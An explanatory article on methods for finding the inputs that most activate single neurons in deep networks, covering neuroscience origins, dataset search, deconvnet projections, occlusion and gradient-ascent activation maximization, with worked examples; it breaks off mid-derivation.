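# Finding the inputs that most activate single neurons in deep networks: methods, findings and limits

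## Units, activations and the idea of a preferred input

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple components arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these components, often millions or billions of them, and nobody decides in advance what most of the components should do. Since about 2009, researchers have tried to find out what individual components do by looking for the input that makes each one respond most strongly. The input is a picture for a network that classifies images and a passage of text for a language model. Researchers hoped this input would show what the component had learned to detect. The approach goes back to recordings from the brains of animals, as does the argument about whether a single cell represents anything on its own.

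### Layers, units and gradients

A deep network is made up of units, also called neurons. A unit takes in a list of numbers and puts out one number, its activation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, input units send their values to a first set of hidden units, so called because they are neither the network's input nor its output. Each hidden unit computes a value from what it receives and passes it on, until the output units have values too. The set of units at each stage is called a layer.

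Each connection has a weight. Activity in the sending unit raises the receiving unit's activity if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A unit with weights w and incoming numbers x outputs f(w·x + b), where w·x is the sum of each weight times its incoming number, b is a constant called the bias, and f is a simple nonlinear function. One common choice of f is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Another is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

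Many image networks are convolutional. In such a network, a unit takes input from only a small patch, such as three by three pixels, and the network applies the same set of weights (a filter) at every position in the image. The units that share a filter form a channel, which researchers often treat as a single unit. A layer with 64 channels on a grid of 50 by 50 positions has 160,000 units but only 64 filters. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, and it grows with depth. For example, if a unit takes input from a three-by-three patch of units, each of which takes input from three by three pixels, its receptive field is five by five pixels.

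The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input number. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that number increased slightly. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the weights while the input stays fixed. To study a trained network, researchers instead freeze the weights and change the image, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019).

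### Single cells in the visual cortex

Nguyen and colleagues trace the idea of a "preferred stimulus" to the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel describe recording from single cells in the brains of forty anaesthetised cats, each facing a screen that showed patterns of white light. They defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where light can influence the cell's firing. The term "receptive field" in neural networks comes from this work.

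Of the 303 cortical cells in the series, they classed 233 as "simple". A simple cell's receptive field had adjacent regions, separated by straight boundaries, where light either raised or lowered the firing rate. They could map these regions with small spots of light and usually use the map to predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to any other shape. If the field had a narrow excitatory centre, the best stationary stimulus was a slit of light that just covered it. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response severely or abolished it, and diffuse light over the whole field had almost no effect.

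The other 70 cells were "complex", and the map failed for them. One did not respond to round spots of any size. After trying many shapes, Hubel and Wiesel found that it responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in the field, as long as the slit stayed horizontal. The cell fired when the light went off above the centre of the field and when it came on below the centre. No single picture sums up a cell like that very well. The count of simple cells is also uncertain, because 117 of the 233 had been studied mainly with moving stimuli, and Hubel and Wiesel acknowledged that further study might have shown some of these to be complex.

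So researchers could work out some cells' best stimulus from a map of the cell's inputs, but for other cells they had to search for it. Much the same is true of artificial networks, where a map of a unit's inputs is enough in the first layer but every later layer requires a search.

### The neuron doctrine and distributed representation

Physiologists soon drew broader conclusions from such cells. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalls the announcement ten years earlier that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to a different pattern in space and time. Engineers working on pattern recognition were then beginning to see such "feature extraction" as a necessary first step. Barlow had worked on the same frog cells and admits that he did not believe much of it at first.

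In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow turned the idea into a doctrine of five propositions, which he called dogmas. The first is that one has to study nervous function at the level of cells and their interactions, rather than at any larger or smaller scale. The second is that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that experience, as well as inheritance, fits each neuron's "trigger feature" to patterns that recur in the world. The last two matter most here. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The fifth is that a high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present. Anyone who accepts the fifth dogma has a good reason to look for the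 input that makes a neuron fire most.

The extreme version of this view is nicknamed the "grandmother cell", a single cell that fires for one's grandmother and nothing else. Barlow's fourth dogma is milder, since it involves a small selection of cells rather than one, but his opponents rejected it too.

Their most influential statement came from work on artificial networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a scheme local if it uses one unit for each thing represented. In a distributed scheme, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. They grant that a local scheme is easier to understand, because the network's structure mirrors that of the knowledge it contains, but they argue against it mostly on grounds of efficiency.

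Suppose a network has to record where a dot lies on a plane, using units that are either on or off. Each unit could cover a small zone that overlaps no other, or the zones could be large and overlapping, so that a dot switches on many units at once and the combination gives its position. Large zones are more accurate, though intuition favours small ones, because the set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the border of a zone, and a moving dot crosses more borders when the zones are large. If n units with zones of radius r encode a feature with k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n times r to the power k − 1. With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding, and noted that it makes the combination of active units far more specific even though each unit is less specific in its meaning. They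 also said that it breaks down when many features crowd together, because each zone then contains several of them.

If a network works like this, searching for one unit's strongest input is not very useful. Every dot in the unit's zone activates it equally, so the search may return any of them. The zone is also much wider than the smallest difference in position that the network can detect.

The disagreement is about what to minimize. Barlow's second dogma calls for few *active* neurons, whereas Hinton and colleagues wanted few units in total. By the second standard, a rarely active unit is a poor use of hardware because it conveys little information. An on-off unit that is on half the time conveys one bit, while one that is on 1% of the time conveys about 0.08 bits. It isn't obvious in advance which aim a trained network will fit better.

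The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky contributed a chapter on the "neural and conceptual interpretation" of such models to the same two-volume collection, edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). The neural level of description lists the activations of single units, and the conceptual level lists the patterns across units that stand for concepts. Smolensky held that a unit has no meaning by itself, because it plays a small part in representing many different things. Training supplies the right values for a network's outputs but, as he later observed in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, not for its hidden units. Researchers therefore have to discover afterwards whatever role the hidden units have.

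Highly selective cells do not settle whether the brain represents each object with its own cell. Neuroscientists have reported cells that respond to particular celebrities, such as the actress Halle Berry, and in 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers used evidence of this kind to argue again for grandmother cells. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that his view of distributed representation was too narrow. A code that spreads each object over many units may still contain some very selective ones.

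A cell can be selective for an input without the rest of the system using its response. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) illustrates this with an imaginary machine that serves people pie, salad, noodles or steak. Four of its outputs drive the arms that serve the food. A fifth, the "grandmother" node, is trained in the same way but drives only a lamp, which turns a different color for each dish. Anyone recording from this node could tell what the client is about to eat, but removing it would not change the meal. Parker and Newsome (1998) drew the same distinction for experiments on the brain. They argued that a region's response properties give clues to its role in perception, but that the only direct approach is to examine what it contributes to the performance of a task.

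Artificial networks seemed a good place to study these questions. Bau (2021) remarks that the debate is hard to settle in neuroscience because nobody can monitor every neuron in a brain, whereas researchers can examine every neuron in an artificial network. They can also switch off any neuron and compute an input that meets a chosen criterion.

### Why the first layer is easy to read

The preferred input of a first-layer unit can be calculated directly from its weights. For example, a unit with two inputs and weights w = (3, 4) has activation 3x₁ + 4x₂, leaving out the bias, which only adds a constant. Doubling x doubles this activation, so there is no strongest input unless the length of x is limited. With the length fixed at 1, the input (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. The strongest activation comes from the input that points in the same direction as the weights. Dividing w by its length,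 √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives this input, x = (0.6, 0.8), and its activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

The product w·x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero, so among inputs of the same length, the one that points in the direction of w gives the largest product. The gradient of this unit points in the same direction, since it is (3, 4) at every point.

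In an image network the weights of a first-layer unit correspond to pixels, so one can print them as a small picture, and that picture is the unit's strongest input up to brightness and contrast. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, note that such filters often look like pen strokes after training on handwritten digits, and like oriented edges after training on patches of natural images. (They measure activation before the sigmoid is applied. The sigmoid never changes which of two inputs scores higher, so the strongest input is the same either way.)

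In this linear case, the preferred input and the unit's response to it determine the response to every other input. The response to any input x is 5 times the dot product of (0.6, 0.8) and x, which for (1, 0) gives 3, as before. Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells came close to this, since a single map of a cell's receptive field predicted its responses to other stimuli.

In deeper layers, a unit's weights can't be displayed directly as an image, because they connect to units in the layer below rather than to pixels. For a second-layer unit, multiplying the two layers' weights together gives a pattern in pixels. Honglak Lee and colleagues did roughly this in 2008, adding up the first-layer filters to which a second-layer unit was most strongly connected, and found what looked like corner detectors. Erhan and colleagues object that this method leaves out the nonlinear function between the layers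 and can mislead because it ignores weaker connections.

Multiplying the weights through the layers can give the wrong answer even in a small network. Suppose one first-layer unit outputs x₁ when x₁ is positive and zero otherwise, and another outputs −x₁ when x₁ is negative and zero otherwise. A second-layer unit that adds the two computes the size of x₁ regardless of sign. With the length of x fixed at 1, this unit has two strongest inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Multiplying the weights through gives (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0), which is a blank image, even though the unit does respond to other inputs. The gradient no longer shows the preferred input directly either, because it points towards (1, 0) when x₁ is positive and towards (−1, 0) when x₁ is negative.

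### Two different maxima

For deeper units, one has to search for the preferred input. One way is to run a collection of real inputs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. Another is to search among all possible inputs of a given size, including ones that nobody has photographed or written. Erhan and colleagues began with the first method and moved to the second as a more general view of the same idea, remarking that they had "needlessly" restricted themselves to the training and test sets. They called the second method activation maximization. In practice, it starts from a random input and follows the gradient to increase the unit's activation.

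The input in a dataset that most activates a unit can differ from the best possible input of the same length. Suppose we test the unit with weights (3, 4) on a dataset of three inputs, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The highest activation is 4.8, from (0.8, 0.6), but the best possible input of that length is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 5. The gap is small here, but it can be very large for images with tens of thousands of pixels, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

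A dataset maximum depends on both the dataset and the network, so a new collection of photographs may produce a different one, but it is at least the kind of input the network might receive in use. The overall maximum depends only on the network and on which inputs we choose to count as possible. Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the input at the average for their data but let individual pixels take values outside the data's range, because confining them to it gave worse results on the digits. An input found this way may be a purer example of what drives the unit. It may also never occur in practice, and then it is unclear how much we can learn from it about how the unit normally behaves. Following the gradient also doesn't guarantee finding the overall maximum, because the search can stop at a lower peak, as the unit with two opposite peaks suggests.

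### The assumption under test

Both searches rest on the same assumption. Erhan and colleagues write that the pattern that activates a unit most strongly could be a "good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". This is true for a linear unit, but for any other unit it is an empirical claim that can fail in more than one way.

A unit's preferred input may be a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour, as it was for the complex cells. To check this, experimenters have shown people a unit's strongest inputs and asked them to predict its response to new ones. For language models, they have scored written descriptions of a neuron against its actual activations. The single unit may also be the wrong thing to study, as Hinton and Smolensky would have expected. Researchers test this by comparing units with other directions, i.e. weighted combinations of the units in a layer, to see whether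 the units are any easier to interpret. A unit may respond clearly to one kind of input while the network makes no use of that response, like the lamp on the food machine, so researchers switch units off and measure what changes in the output. Theorists have tried to explain why a network with more features to represent than units to hold them might end up with units that respond to several unrelated things.

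## Searching a dataset for a unit's strongest inputs

Searching a dataset is the simpler of the two ways to look for the inputs that most activate a unit. It requires only the unit's activation on each input, not gradients. It became popular largely because it returns ordinary photographs that people can recognise. Between 2011 and 2014, several groups used it and reported finding units in image networks that respond to faces, dogs, text or lamps.

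### The procedure

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) give a clear early description of this method in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They had built a system that locates objects in photographs. To see what its network had learned, they used one unit at a time as if it were an object detector.

1. Choose images that the network did not see in training, since it may have fitted peculiarities of the ones it did see. Girshick and colleagues used the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard object-detection dataset, and cut each into about 2,000 candidate regions, for a total of about 10 million.
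2. Run every region through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Sort the regions from highest to lowest activation.
4. Where high-scoring regions overlap heavily, keep only the best one, so that a single photograph does not fill the list.
5. Display the top k regions, and mark or crop to the unit's receptive field in each.

The same procedure works for a language model, with passages of text in place of images.

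The units came from the output of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels on a six-by-six grid. Counting each channel as one unit gives 256 units, and Girshick and colleagues printed the top 16 regions for six of them, chosen as a representative sample. One unit's regions showed people, and another's showed text. Others had red blobs or shiny reflections in common. One unit responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They did not average the regions, because they wanted to see such differences. They reached a view between Barlow's and Hinton's, that the network seemed to combine a small number of units tuned to particular classes with a distributed representation of shape, texture, color and material.

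### Choices that change the result

A channel has one activation for every position in the image, so ranking whole images requires turning many numbers into one. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) writes an image's score as g(f), where f is the set of activations at all positions and g is whatever function the researcher uses to combine them. (It ranks images for directions that a second network has learned rather than for single units, but the step is the same.)

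Two common choices for g are the maximum and the sum. The maximum favours images with one small patch that activates the channel strongly, while the sum favours images that activate it moderately all over. For example, if a channel has four positions, with activations of 9, 0, 0, 0 on image A and 3, 3, 3, 3 on image B, the maximum ranks A first, by 9 to 3, and the sum ranks B first, by 12 to 9. The mean gives the same order as the sum if every image has the same number of positions. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out a problem with the sum when activations can be negative. An image with activations of 9, −5, −4 and 0 has a sum of zero, although its maximum is the same as A's.

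Contrast can also affect the ranking, since a high-contrast picture may outrank a fainter one that better matches the unit's preferred pattern. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) corrects for this in a study of neurons in monkey visual cortex. It ranks 1.2 million photographs using a "digital twin", a model that predicts each neuron's response. Before ranking, it scales every photograph so that the vector of pixel values within the neuron's receptive field has the same norm.

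The choice of dataset defines which concepts a researcher can extract, according to Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues. Their paper *DUNE* (2026) introduces a method for splitting up units that respond to several things. They also note that a larger k, the number of top inputs examined, takes in a broader range of activations and may reveal more of the concepts that a unit responds to. Published values of k vary a lot, and researchers often seem to choose them for convenience, but *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares several. In that study, an AI model judged how far each neuron responds to a single concept after seeing its top 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 images, and the researchers settled on 20.

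A search can rank whole images or small patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that whole images were uninformative for interpreting learned features in early layers, which often activate on only a few patches, sometimes just one. Displaying the top patches instead made these features easier to interpret.

### Faces, cats and bodies from unlabelled video

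A unit's top images don't measure how well it detects anything. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) also scored units on a test set. They wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which images contained faces. The conjecture that the brain has "grandmother neurons" inspired their work.

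Le et al. (2012) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct the frames from its own internal activations. The network had a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. They tested it on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron, they found the lowest and highest activation on these images and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds in between. They then classified each image as a face or not by whether the neuron's activation was above or below a threshold, and scored the neuron by its accuracy at the best threshold.

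The best neuron scored 81.7%. Calling every image a non-face would score 64.8%, and the best neuron in the same network before training scored 67%. Le and colleagues also tried 100,000 random patches from the training images as simple filters, scoring each test image by its similarity to the patch, and the best of these reached 74%. They chose the best neuron and its threshold on the same images that they used for scoring, which inflates the result. But they chose the best filter in the same way, so inflation alone doesn't easily explain the gap of nearly eight points. When they removed the training images in which a standard program detected a face, the best neuron fell to 72.5%, about the level of the best filter.

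They repeated the test for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of positive images, and the best neurons scored about 77% and 75% respectively. These scores are lower than the study's reputation might suggest.

Le and colleagues also printed the 48 test images that most activated the face neuron and took them as confirmation that it had learned the concept of a face. But the neuron's accuracy was 81.7%, so about 6,800 of the 37,000 images were on the wrong side of the threshold. The top images for the body neuron were all black and white only because the body test set contained only black-and-white images.

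### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Even when a unit's top images clearly share a feature, that feature may not be what activated the unit. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) developed a way to highlight the parts of an image responsible for an activation. They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, then collected the top nine activations on separate validation images for a random selection of channels. Next to each image patch, they displayed a projection of the activation back into pixels, computed with a "deconvolutional network", or deconvnet.

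A deconvnet runs the network's operations roughly in reverse. The researcher feeds an image forward, picks one activation in a layer and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. Three operations then map the remaining activation to the layer below.

The deconvnet's first operation is unpooling. In the original network, a pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and discards its position, so the deconvnet records that position in a "switch". If a two-by-two neighbourhood contains 1 and 5 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row, pooling passes on 5 and the switch records "top right". Unpooling then puts the signal back in the top right and fills the other three places with zeros. The second operation is a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, as in the original network. The third applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and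 horizontally, to spread the signal over the units that feed into that layer. Repeating the three operations for each layer produces an image with structure only where the input contributed to the chosen activation.

For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all highlighted grass in the background. Someone looking only at the photographs would probably have tried to find a link between the objects in the foreground. Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and combinations of edge and color in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses in the fifth. They also used the projections to improve the network. In an earlier design, the second-layer projections contained artifacts because the network sampled the image too coarsely. Sampling more finely, with smaller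 first-layer filters, improved classification.

Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that a projection resembles a piece of the original photograph, because the switches come from that image. Some of its recognisable detail may therefore reflect where the maxima were in the photograph rather than what the unit requires.

They checked the projections more directly by sliding a grey square over the image and recording the channel's total activation at each position. Activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure that the projection had highlighted. They illustrate this with only three photographs, but these also show that the strongest channel and the network's classification can depend on different parts of an image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to the lettering on the car, while the classification depended most on the wheel.

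### Covering patches and labelling units

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) covered small patches of images to measure how much each part affected a unit's activation. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 types of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, and the other trained to classify the objects in ImageNet. For each unit, they took the images with the highest activations from a set of about 200,000, half of them scenes and half objects. They made about 5,000 copies of each top image, each with an 11 by 11 pixel patch covered, moving the patch three pixels at a time. The changes in activation across the copies gave a map for each image. They then centred each map on the location of the unit's peak activation and averaged the maps.

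The result is an estimate of the unit's actual receptive field, as opposed to the theoretical one that follows from the network's design. Zhou and colleagues give these average widths for the scene network:

| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 52.1 |
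| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.0 |
| Fifth pooling layer | 195 | 72.0 |

In the last of these layers, the part of the image that strongly affects a unit covers only about 14% of its theoretical receptive field. The basic procedure crops to the whole theoretical field, so most of each crop has little effect on the unit.

Covering a patch of the image measures the unit's actual response, whereas a projection approximates running the network in reverse. But the covering method takes thousands of runs per image, and it can miss a cause that appears twice. If a photograph contains two dogs and a channel's score is its maximum over all positions, covering one dog may leave the score unchanged.

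Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields to cut out the relevant region of each top image, then showed paid online workers 60 regions for each unit. Workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the regions that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colors and lines up to whole scenes. Three of the 60 were attention checks, images that should not fit the theme, and workers had to reject them before they could submit. A unit's precision was the share of regions that fit the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Colors and simple elements were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones.

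The main finding was that the scene network had units that detected objects, although it had been given no object labels. In its last pooling layer, 15 of the 256 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each lamp unit responding most strongly to a different type of lamp. The other network had 15 units that detected dogs, which are common in ImageNet. To find out why certain objects had units, Zhou and colleagues used 8,220 scene photographs in which people had outlined every object. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and 0.84 with the number of scene types for which the object was the most informative clue. So the network seems to have learned the objects that were useful for its task, rather than simply the common ones.

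This is better evidence than a page of selected examples, since it covers every unit and the labels came from people with no stake in the result. It still has gaps. In the scene network's last pooling layer, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network represented scenes partly through textures or parts of objects. Precision over the top 60 regions also does not measure how many lamps a lamp unit misses. They tested some units for this on the outlined photographs, and many performed well. They did not ask workers to label top images for random combinations of units, so there is no baseline for the 60%.

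### What top examples leave open

Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that is activated by a picture of a bird on a tree branch, but it is unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Covering the bird and leaving the branch visible can often settle this. However, covering patches can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels. If the bird is red, covering it also removes the red, the feathers and the beak. Looking at more top examples will help only if the dataset contains red things other than birds, or birds of other colors.

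A short list can also omit some of what a unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presents software that displays every channel's activations live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. The top nine images for one channel were all human faces, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. Another channel had dog faces and no flowers in its top nine, yet it responded to flowers on a blanket.

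Enlarging the dataset can make this problem worse. Suppose dog faces give a unit activations between 5 and 10, and flowers give it between 4 and 7. In a small dataset, the top nine might include a flower or two. A large one will have at least nine dog faces above 7, so no flowers will make the list. Girshick and colleagues could see that one of their units responded to both dog faces and dot arrays only because both kinds reached the top 16. Researchers have since developed ways to bring out a unit's different facets deliberately.

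The theme often weakens further down the ranking. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces an automatic method for labelling units, checks the most interpretable units in two image networks. The labels fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show things only slightly related to the label. This may be partly because the dataset had few images of each concept. If only 0.1% of the photographs contain a lamp, even a perfect lamp detector will have other things in the rest of its top 1%. But the weaker activations still feed into the next layer, and the top examples don't account for them.

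O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, tested whether inputs that moderately activate a unit reveal something that its strongest inputs don't. They trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so position was a partly reliable shortcut. A comparison of the network's internal activations across images confirmed that it had learned to use position to some extent. But the six images that most activated the "square" output unit didn't show this, since they were all large squares and were not concentrated on the left. Among six random images with activations near zero, where the network was undecided, three were other shapes on the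 left.

Six images is a tiny sample, and O'Mahony and colleagues already knew which bias to look for, which helped. They also tried the idea on two standard benchmarks for such shortcuts, one of celebrity photographs and one of bird photographs. They retrained the network on images that produced moderate activations, and report that it relied less on the shortcut afterwards.

The lowest-ranked inputs suppress some units. *Letting the neural code speak* keeps both the most and the least activating images for each monkey neuron, because many neurons in the visual cortex fire steadily at rest and certain features reduce their firing. The most activating images alone don't show which features do this.

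The search can only return images that are in the dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues note that many informative images may be missing. For example, Girshick and colleagues' unit for dog faces and dot arrays might respond most to a pattern of dark spots on a pale background, which a dog's eyes and nose resemble. If no photograph in the dataset contained that pattern on its own, the search would still return dogs and dots, and the unit would seem to respond to two unrelated things.

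## Computing a strongest input by gradient ascent

Activation maximization can find patterns that no photograph contains, because it computes the input by following the gradient from an arbitrary starting image. Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 that it worked surprisingly well on small images. It worked less well on larger images, and others later found that some of the strongest inputs to an image classifier don't look like anything recognizable.

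### The objective and the algorithm

Let h(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on input x, with the network's weights frozen. Erhan and colleagues looked for

x* = arg max h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, i.e. the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. They set ρ to the average length of the inputs in the dataset. Their search went as follows.

1. Start with a random image, drawing each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1.
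2. Compute the gradient of h at the current image, which takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, giving x + ε∇h(x), where ε is the step size.
4. Rescale the result to length ρ, since the step usually changes the length.
5. Repeat from the second step until the activation hardly rises any more.

The researcher has to choose the step size and when to stop. Erhan and colleagues found that one step size suited all the units in a layer.

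Measuring h before the sigmoid, as they did, makes the search easier because the sigmoid is nearly flat when the unit's weighted sum is far from zero. At a sum of 10 or −10, its slope is about 0.00005, so the gradient of the sigmoid's output would almost vanish and the search would stall. The units in lower layers still apply their own sigmoids, so h can have several peaks.

Berkes and Wiskott (2002), in *Applying Slow Feature Analysis to Image Sequences Yields a Rich Repertoire*, computed best inputs before Erhan and colleagues, who believed that the method was new. It may have been new for deep networks, since Berkes and Wiskott studied simpler units, whose outputs were polynomials of degree two. Like Erhan and colleagues, they fixed the input's length at the mean for the training inputs. They also computed the input that lowers each unit's output most, and the changes to the best input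 that affect the output least. For most units the best input was a small patch of stripes, and shifting the stripes sideways never reduced the response by more than 20%. These units therefore behaved like Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells, which can't be seen from the best input alone. Berkes and Wiskott warned that such inputs "only give a first hint" of how a unit responds. Erhan, in *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, later described tools for displaying the whole range of inputs over which a unit in a deep network keeps responding.

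According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), activation maximization needs less computation than a dataset search. This is true for one unit, but the advantage shrinks as the number of units grows, because one run through a dataset gives the activations of every unit, whereas gradient ascent must be run separately for each. If gradient ascent takes 500 steps per unit, each with a forward and a backward pass, then 1,000 units require a million passes, close to the 1.3 million needed to run through ImageNet's photographs once.

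### A unit with two causes

Let a and b be the strengths of two patterns in an image, say a dog's face and a flower. Suppose a unit's activation is max(0, a) + 0.9·max(0, b), so it responds to either pattern but slightly more to the dog's face. The input (a, b) must have length 1.

At (0.6, 0.8) the activation is 0.6 + 0.72 = 1.32. Both strengths are positive, so the gradient is (1, 0.9). A step of 0.5 along it leads to (1.1, 1.25), which has a length of about 1.665. Dividing by that length gives (0.66, 0.75), with an activation of 1.336. More steps of the same kind bring the input close to the optimum:

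| Steps taken | a | b | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.320 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.336 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.342 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.344 |
| Optimum | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.345 |

Now suppose every image in the dataset contains only one of the patterns, at full strength. Images of dogs, (1, 0), give an activation of 1, and images of flowers, (0, 1), give 0.9. If there are enough dogs to fill the list, the top examples show only dogs, although flowers activate the unit 90% as strongly. Gradient ascent also fails, because it returns a mixture of dog and flower that occurs in no image and gives an activation about a third higher than any image in the dataset.

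The mixture shows that both patterns raise the activation, but not whether the unit needs both. A second unit, with activation max(0, a + 0.9b − 1.1), has the same best input, (0.74, 0.67), but responds only to the two patterns together. Its activation is zero for a dog alone or a flower alone, while the first unit responds to either. Testing each unit on a dog and a flower separately would tell them apart.

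The result also depends on where the search starts. For the first unit, a negative a contributes nothing, so the gradient at (−0.6, 0.8) is (0, 0.9) and a search from there ends at the flower alone. A search from (0.6, −0.8) ends at the dog alone, and one from (−0.6, −0.8) never moves because the gradient there is zero. Several starts could therefore reveal both causes. But if a and b were pixel values drawn between 0 and 1, as in Erhan and colleagues' procedure, both would be positive and every start would lead to the mixture.

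### Nine starts, mostly one pattern

Erhan and colleagues tried their method on two kinds of network, training both one layer at a time and without labels. The first was a deep belief net, a stack of three layers that learns a probability distribution over its inputs and can generate new ones. The second was a stacked denoising auto-encoder, in which each layer learned to reconstruct a clean input from one corrupted with random specks of noise. They used one dataset of 2.5 million distorted images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and another of 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

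For each unit in the second and third layers, they ran the search from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations. They had expected more difficulty, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the activations of units in these networks tend to have a single peak.

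Some of the third-layer patterns for digits looked like rough digits. For natural images, the second layer of the deep belief net had units for gratings, and the upper layers of the auto-encoder had units for corners, among other things. The computed patterns also changed the researchers' opinion of the deep belief net trained on natural patches. Its first-layer filters looked poor, and someone who had seen only those might have dismissed it, but the patterns for its higher layers suggested that it had learned something interesting.

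Erhan and colleagues then checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit. They fed each unit's pattern into the network and recorded how strongly the other units responded, scaling the responses so that units which respond to almost everything would not dominate the comparison. Mostly, each unit responded strongly to its own pattern and less to the others, so the search was not just finding an image that activates most units. However, the check only shows that a pattern activates other units fairly weakly. It doesn't show that the unit responds to only one kind of pattern, and the dog-and-flower unit would pass easily if no other unit responded to dogs or flowers.

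When they moved to natural patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single optimum. They suggested that these images were too complex for the method, while digits and 12 by 12 patches were simple enough. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, because the digit images were larger than the 20 by 20 patches. They doubted that one could still find a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew, though they thought convolutional networks might help.

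In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that searches in convolutional networks often converge to similar results from different random starts. They regard this as a drawback, because a unit may respond to several kinds of input, or facets, and the search keeps returning one of them. Agreement between starts is therefore good evidence that the search is reliable, but much weaker evidence that the unit responds to only one kind of input.

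### Sampling with a unit switched on, and combining filters

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximization with two other ways of visualizing a unit. One works only for networks that can generate inputs, such as deep belief nets. They fixed ("clamped") one unit at 1, repeatedly drew random values for the other units in its layer and the layer below, and passed the results down through the network to produce images. They could view many images or average them.

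For digits, the samples looked like training examples, and their average looked like one digit or two superimposed digits. The patterns from activation maximization looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might describe the unit more accurately, since other units also help to shape a sample. They considered the two methods complementary. Sampling produces examples and leaves the researcher to decide what they have in common, while activation maximization produces a feature and leaves the researcher to decide which examples fit it.

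Bayes' rule explains much of the difference. The probability that the unit is on, given an image x, is

p(on | x) = p(x | on) · p(on) / p(x).

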